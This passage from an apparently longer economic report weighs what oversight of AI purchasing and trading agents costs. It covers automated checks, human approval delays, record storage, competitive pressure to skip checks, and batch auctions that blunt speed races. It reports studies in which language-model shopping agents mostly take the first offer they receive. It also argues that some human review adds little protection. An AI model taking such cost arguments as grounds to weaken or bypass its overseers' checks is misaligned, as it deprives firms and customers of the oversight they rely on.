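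When firms raced to trade shares in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, the winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. An 8.3 millisecond check lasts 830 to 1,660 times as long as that, and even the 48 microseconds in *Agent Flight Recorder* would usually be enough to lose the race. A typical FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day. Each race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in those shares. Six firms won 82 percent of the races.

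An agent that takes seconds to generate an order couldn't win these races even if nothing checked its orders. A trading firm could still use one to choose a strategy and have fast software with simple numerical limits place the orders. Because the language model wouldn't be placing orders, its slower checks would put the firm at little disadvantage.

Delays matter less in online checkout. If a shopping agent takes 20 steps to buy headphones, with an 8.3-millisecond check at each, the checks add 166 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so 20 calls take at least 20 seconds, and the checks lengthen the purchase by less than 1 percent. Having a second model review every step at 500 milliseconds each would add ten seconds, while having it review only the final order would add half a second.

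The same check adds proportionally more time to quick tasks that don't involve a language model. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports an overhead of about 2.7 milliseconds, which lengthened a minimal task by 65.9 percent but a batch of simultaneous tasks by 4.4 percent.

The delay is negligible for the sensor order. If the purchasing agent searches and negotiates for two days and makes 200 tool calls, the checks add less than two seconds in total.

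### Waiting for a person

Human approval takes much longer. When Aegis holds a call for a person to review, it pauses the agent and checks for a decision every two seconds. If the decision comes at a random moment, this adds an average delay of one second, about 120 times as long as the automated check. The request also expires after five minutes. A production manager might need only two minutes to read the sensor order, but would miss the deadline if they were in a meeting for the next hour.

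*Mandato* describes a plan to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request. Those figures would help a firm estimate the cost of delay under its own approval rule. That cost depends on how long a request waits for a reviewer as well as how long the reviewer takes to read it.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that even a short wait can lose a sale. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which customers' agents searched a catalogue for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid for one. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first.

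Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but the smallest gap they report is 4.5-fold: when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, it took the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. The businesses and customers were synthetic, none of them learned from experience, and newer models have since replaced those tested. If the competing proposals were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. But an agent that accepts before the others arrive can't check whether they are better, and these agents had instructions to look for the lowest price.

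Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent asks three suppliers for 10,000 sensors. The agents for suppliers A and B each quote £5 per sensor within 20 seconds. Supplier C's agent would quote £4.80, but C requires a manager to approve any quote above £20,000, which takes 15 minutes. By then the purchasing agent has accepted A's offer. C loses a £48,000 sale, and the manufacturer pays £2,000 more than it would have paid C.

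Even the smallest gap in the experiment would be expensive for C. Suppose it answers 100 such requests a year and earns £1,000 on each sale. If 60 percent of the requests lead to a sale, it earns £60,000. If 13.3 percent do, it earns £13,300, a difference of £467 per quote. In the earlier invented example, a good review of a £50,000 order saved an average of £150. If C's reviews save about as much, C is better off without them, even though they catch mistakes.

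C could avoid most of this delay by approving a range in advance. Its manager might authorise the sales agent to quote £4.80 or more each for up to 20,000 standard sensors, and review only requests outside that range. C's agent could also send a provisional quote at once and confirm it after approval, but a buyer's agent that favours the first firm offer might ignore the provisional quote.

The manufacturer loses less by making its own agent wait, because it decides when to buy. It can collect quotes, then ask the production manager to approve the best one. The main risk is that the offer expires or someone else buys the stock. Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions, although their results show how a seller could lose business by doing so.

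### Storage and reviewers

Proof that a record hasn't changed takes up little space. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds 512 bytes to each event. If a large firm's agents place a million orders a year and each order produces 200 events, the proof takes up about 102 gigabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it for a year costs about $25.

The evidence takes up more space. If the firm also saves 20 web pages of two megabytes for each order, it adds 40 terabytes a year, which cost about $9,600 annually to store. Keeping each year's pages for six years would eventually raise the annual bill to about $58,000, or less than six cents per new order. Deleting the pages after a few months would cut most of that, so what a firm keeps affects the bill far more than the cryptography it uses.

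McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) attributes 70 to 75 percent of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent to human oversight, and another 20 to 25 percent to charges for the model's tokens. McKinsey doesn't say how many banks it examined or how it calculated the shares. It says the reviewers are often risk specialists and other experts, and expects them to review 10 to 20 percent of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers.

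The percentage covers only costs that rise with use, not fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. In McKinsey's example, an agent that signs up 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and one that signs up twice as many costs $15,000 to $20,000. The extra 2,500 customers therefore add about $5,000. If oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the costs that rise with use, it would account for roughly 23 to 38 percent of the total cost at the lower volume and 35 to 50 percent at the higher one.

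Oversight's share of an agent's cost rises whenever tokens get cheaper, so a high share also doesn't show that the agent is a bad investment. In another McKinsey illustration, the cost of opening a bank account falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even though two to four teams of people supervise the agents. A bank that wants to save more would gain most by reducing the number of cases that need review. McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that a fifth of survey respondents said their organisations had limited their use of AI because of its operating costs, which include more than oversight.

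### Do fixed costs weigh more on small firms?

McKinsey's onboarding agent costs $4 to $6 per customer at 2,500 customers and $3 to $4 at 5,000, because the fixed costs are spread over more customers. Record-keeping also has fixed costs. If writing the rules, connecting the logs and paying a specialist to maintain them costs £20,000 a year, a firm whose agents place 100,000 orders a year would pay 20 pence per order, while a firm with 500 orders would pay £40.

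Unlike record-keeping, human approval costs more as the number of reviews rises. The owner of a small manufacturer with ten orders a week could read them all in 20 minutes. A large firm might need a team of reviewers and software to divide the work among them. Small firms may therefore find approvals affordable and good records expensive, while large firms may find the reverse.

Shared systems could reduce the burden. Aegis is free, and a marketplace or payment company could keep records for thousands of small sellers in one format. Each seller would pay less but would depend on an intermediary that could raise its fees. Sharing also doesn't guarantee low costs, as brokers found with the Consolidated Audit Trail. A law could exempt small firms, but a supplier without records would be harder to trust, and some buyers' agents might avoid it.

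### Do rules written for people hold agents back?

Clemens (2026), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, expects agents to save buyers time and money by tracking thousands of listings and matching supply to demand. His paper, *Agentic Commerce is Coming, but Regulation Meant for Humans Will Slow It Down*, argues that existing rules put those gains at risk because they assume that a person authorised each transaction.

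Clemens's examples come from US law. Healthcare, food and financial firms have procurement requirements that assume human authorisation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires company executives to certify that they have designed and evaluated their internal controls, and it is unclear whether an agent's settings and logs count as evidence of a control. It is also unclear how Regulation E applies when an agent orders the wrong item. He argues that businesses will build this uncertainty into their prices, and that costly workarounds will become standard if regulators wait too long.

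Evidence on how reviewers perform strengthens his argument. Suppose a medical device maker's agent agrees on a price for sensors in two minutes, then waits two days for a signature because the company's auditors expect one. If the manager who signs would miss most wrong orders anyway, the delay adds little protection. A competitor whose auditors accept an automatic spending limit buys sooner and may be just as safe.

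Clemens gives no estimate of what these rules cost or how many purchases they delay. He repeats Visa's prediction that 2025 would be the last year consumers shopped and checked out alone. In late 2026, agents still placed only a tiny share of online orders. Legal uncertainty may have slowed uptake, but so may shoppers' reluctance to let an agent buy without approval.

Clemens wants regulators to update audit-trail standards to cover logs made by AI, and to confirm that consumers who use an agent keep their right to dispute errors. He mainly objects to rules that accept only a human signature as proof of control. He isn't asking for fewer records, so a firm could agree with him and still keep every record the sensor order needs.

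### Can records pay for themselves?

Good records could save the manufacturer money in three ways: cheaper disputes, cheaper insurance, and better terms from suppliers and banks.

Whether records save money overall depends on how many disputes there are. Suppose they cost the manufacturer £5,000 a year, each dispute costs £3,000 in staff time and legal fees, and good evidence halves that. With five disputes a year, the records would save £7,500, which is more than they cost, but with two they would save only £3,000.

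Winning more disputes would save the manufacturer more money, but at the other side's expense. A record can also prove that the manufacturer's own agent made the mistake. A firm with an unreliable agent may therefore prefer a vague log, even though clear records would settle disputes faster and help it fix the agent. This is a reason to expect firms to record too little when each decides alone.

An insurer may charge less if it can check how often an agent makes mistakes. If the manufacturer could show that its agent made mistakes half as often as in the earlier example, the minimum premium for the sensor order would fall from £250 to £125. An insurer without that evidence has to allow for the agent being worse than average.

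Suppliers and payment firms may also prefer agents they can identify. American Express has committed to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents, an early example of better terms for identifiable agents. That commitment is tied to registration, so it doesn't show that a complete audit trail would earn a discount.

These mechanisms give a firm good reason to expect savings, but they don't show how much it would save. A fair test would compare dispute costs, premiums and lost sales at similar firms with and without linked records. Until a firm has its own figures, it can more easily justify signed orders and receipts, which cost almost nothing to store, than an expensive system that records everything.

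### When a rival skips the check

A control can benefit a whole industry and still lose money for the first firm to adopt it. Suppose suppliers A and B compete for orders that would bring in £100,000 of profit a year before the cost of checks and mistakes. Having a person check its quotes costs a supplier 10 percent of its profit, while mistakes cost it 30 percent if it skips the check. If both check or both skip, they share the orders equally. If only one checks, its quotes arrive second and it wins 20 percent of the orders, close to the ratio between third and first proposals in the mildest Magentic Marketplace result.

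| | B checks | B skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A earns £45,000, B earns £45,000 | A earns £18,000, B earns £56,000 |
| A skips the check | A earns £56,000, B earns £18,000 | A earns £35,000, B earns £35,000 |

A and B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by skipping the check, whatever the other does, so both skip it and earn £35,000 each. They would have earned £45,000 each if both had checked.

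The result depends on the invented figures. If mistakes cost more than 64 percent of profit, each supplier would do better to check, whether or not the other did. Firms may also skip a check because some of the harm falls on other people. A marketplace rule or law requiring every supplier to check would remove the advantage of skipping, if somebody enforced it.

A firm that keeps signed records of its orders gets only half of a two-sided receipt if its supplier's software can't sign too. Each firm may wait for others to adopt a format before paying for it, even when none would lose by going first. A large buyer or marketplace can end the wait by choosing a format and requiring it.

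### Would business move somewhere with weaker rules?

Moving an agent's computers abroad often wouldn't free a firm from the rules. The EU's AI Act can apply to a provider based elsewhere that sells its system in the EU, and a shop that targets European consumers usually can't avoid European consumer law by running its sales agent in another country. A firm would have to give up its European customers to escape the rules completely.

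Businesses can more easily avoid approval rules when they contract with each other. A manufacturer and its supplier can generally choose which country's law governs their deal, and the manufacturer can send its agent to a marketplace that doesn't require human approval.

European share trading provides some evidence that activity moves when rules change. MiFID II capped trading in dark pools, which are venues that don't display orders before a trade. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that periodic auctions then grew enough for the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, to open a formal review. This suggests that one marketplace's approval rule would be easier to avoid than a rule covering every marketplace in the EU. It doesn't show that manufacturers or their agents would leave the EU, because moving a business to another country is expensive, while redirecting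 an order to another European venue costs a trader very little.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Market designers have also tried to reduce the reward for being fast. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim blame trading races on the way exchanges handle orders one at a time, in order of arrival. This means somebody wins even if several firms react to the same news almost simultaneously. Firms had already spent heavily on microwave links that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York to 8.5 milliseconds, about as long as one Aegis check takes.

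Their alternative is the frequent batch auction. As *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) explains, the exchange collects orders over a short interval, for example 100 milliseconds to one second, and then completes all the trades at a single price. Suppose three buyers offer at most £10.03, £10.02 and £10.00 for a share, and three sellers want at least £9.99, £10.01 and £10.04. At any price between £10.01 and £10.02, exactly two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade, so the exchange picks a price in that range and completes two trades. The buyer who offered £10.03 gains nothing by arriving before the one who offered £10.02.

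If an interval lasts 100 milliseconds, an agent that spends 8.3 milliseconds on a check can still join the same batch as a faster rival and lose no priority. It misses the batch only if the news arrives in the last 8.3 milliseconds. *Libra* (2019) gives a formula for this. If L is the length of the interval and d is the slower trader's delay, and news is equally likely at any moment, the chance of landing in the same batch is:

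(L − d) ÷ L = (100 − 8.3) ÷ 100 = 91.7 percent

*Libra* assumes that two traders in the same batch have an equal chance of getting the trade, so the checked agent would win about 46 percent of the time. Under continuous trading, it would lose almost every race. With a one-second batch interval, its chance of joining the batch rises to over 99 percent. An agent that had to wait two minutes for human approval would miss the batch at either interval.

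Aquilina and colleagues estimate that designs which eliminate latency arbitrage would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately by 17 percent. They based this on races on one exchange in 2015, and no exchange in the study had adopted such a design. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that batching makes everybody wait for the auction, including traders for whom waiting is expensive, and that nobody knows beforehand whether their order will trade. Prices can go out of date if the interval between auctions is long, but a very short interval still rewards speed. *AHEAD* (2020) reports Budish, Cramton and Shim's estimate that the interval must last about 100 milliseconds to eliminate the speed advantage.

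Several European venues run frequent batch auctions alongside continuous trading. In April 2026, ESMA reported that continuous trading on public order books fell between 2022 and 2025, while frequent batch auctions and some other forms of trading grew. Traders will therefore use batch auctions, but those who prefer to compete on speed can still trade continuously.

The US exchange IEX has a speed bump, a deliberate delay that holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. This gives IEX time to update certain waiting orders before a fast trader can exploit an old price. The delay wouldn't help an agent slowed by a check, because IEX delays its rival's order by the same amount and the agent is still 8.3 milliseconds behind. *Liquid Speed* (2019) cites a warning by Brolley and Cimon that an exchange may design its speed bump to increase its own profits, which need not end the race for speed.

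### A closing time for quotes

The manufacturer can batch the quotes for its own purchases without anyone's permission. Its purchasing agent could ask five suppliers for quotes, set a closing time two hours later, and open the quotes together. The software around the agent should enforce the closing time so the agent can't accept the first offer early. Supplier C then has time for its 15-minute approval, and the manufacturer sees the £4.80 quote.

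Waiting also changes the suppliers' incentives. In the example with two suppliers, each would now win half the orders whether or not it checked its quotes. It would earn £45,000 with the check and £35,000 without, so both would choose to check.

Most models seem able to compare offers they see together. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 language models thousands of choices between hotels, each in both possible orders. Twenty-three responded to the hotels' features, while five, all small or older models, picked the first hotel listed 88 to 100 percent of the time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found that AI shopping agents strongly favour options that appear early. The manufacturer's software should therefore shuffle the quotes, or compare them twice in different orders and ask a person when the answers differ.

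A closing time can raise the price, because a supplier that has to keep its £5 offer open for two hours may add a few pence in case its own costs rise. If a missing sensor has stopped the production line, the manufacturer can't wait two hours. It would have to set a much shorter deadline, and suppliers whose quotes need a manager's approval would probably miss it.
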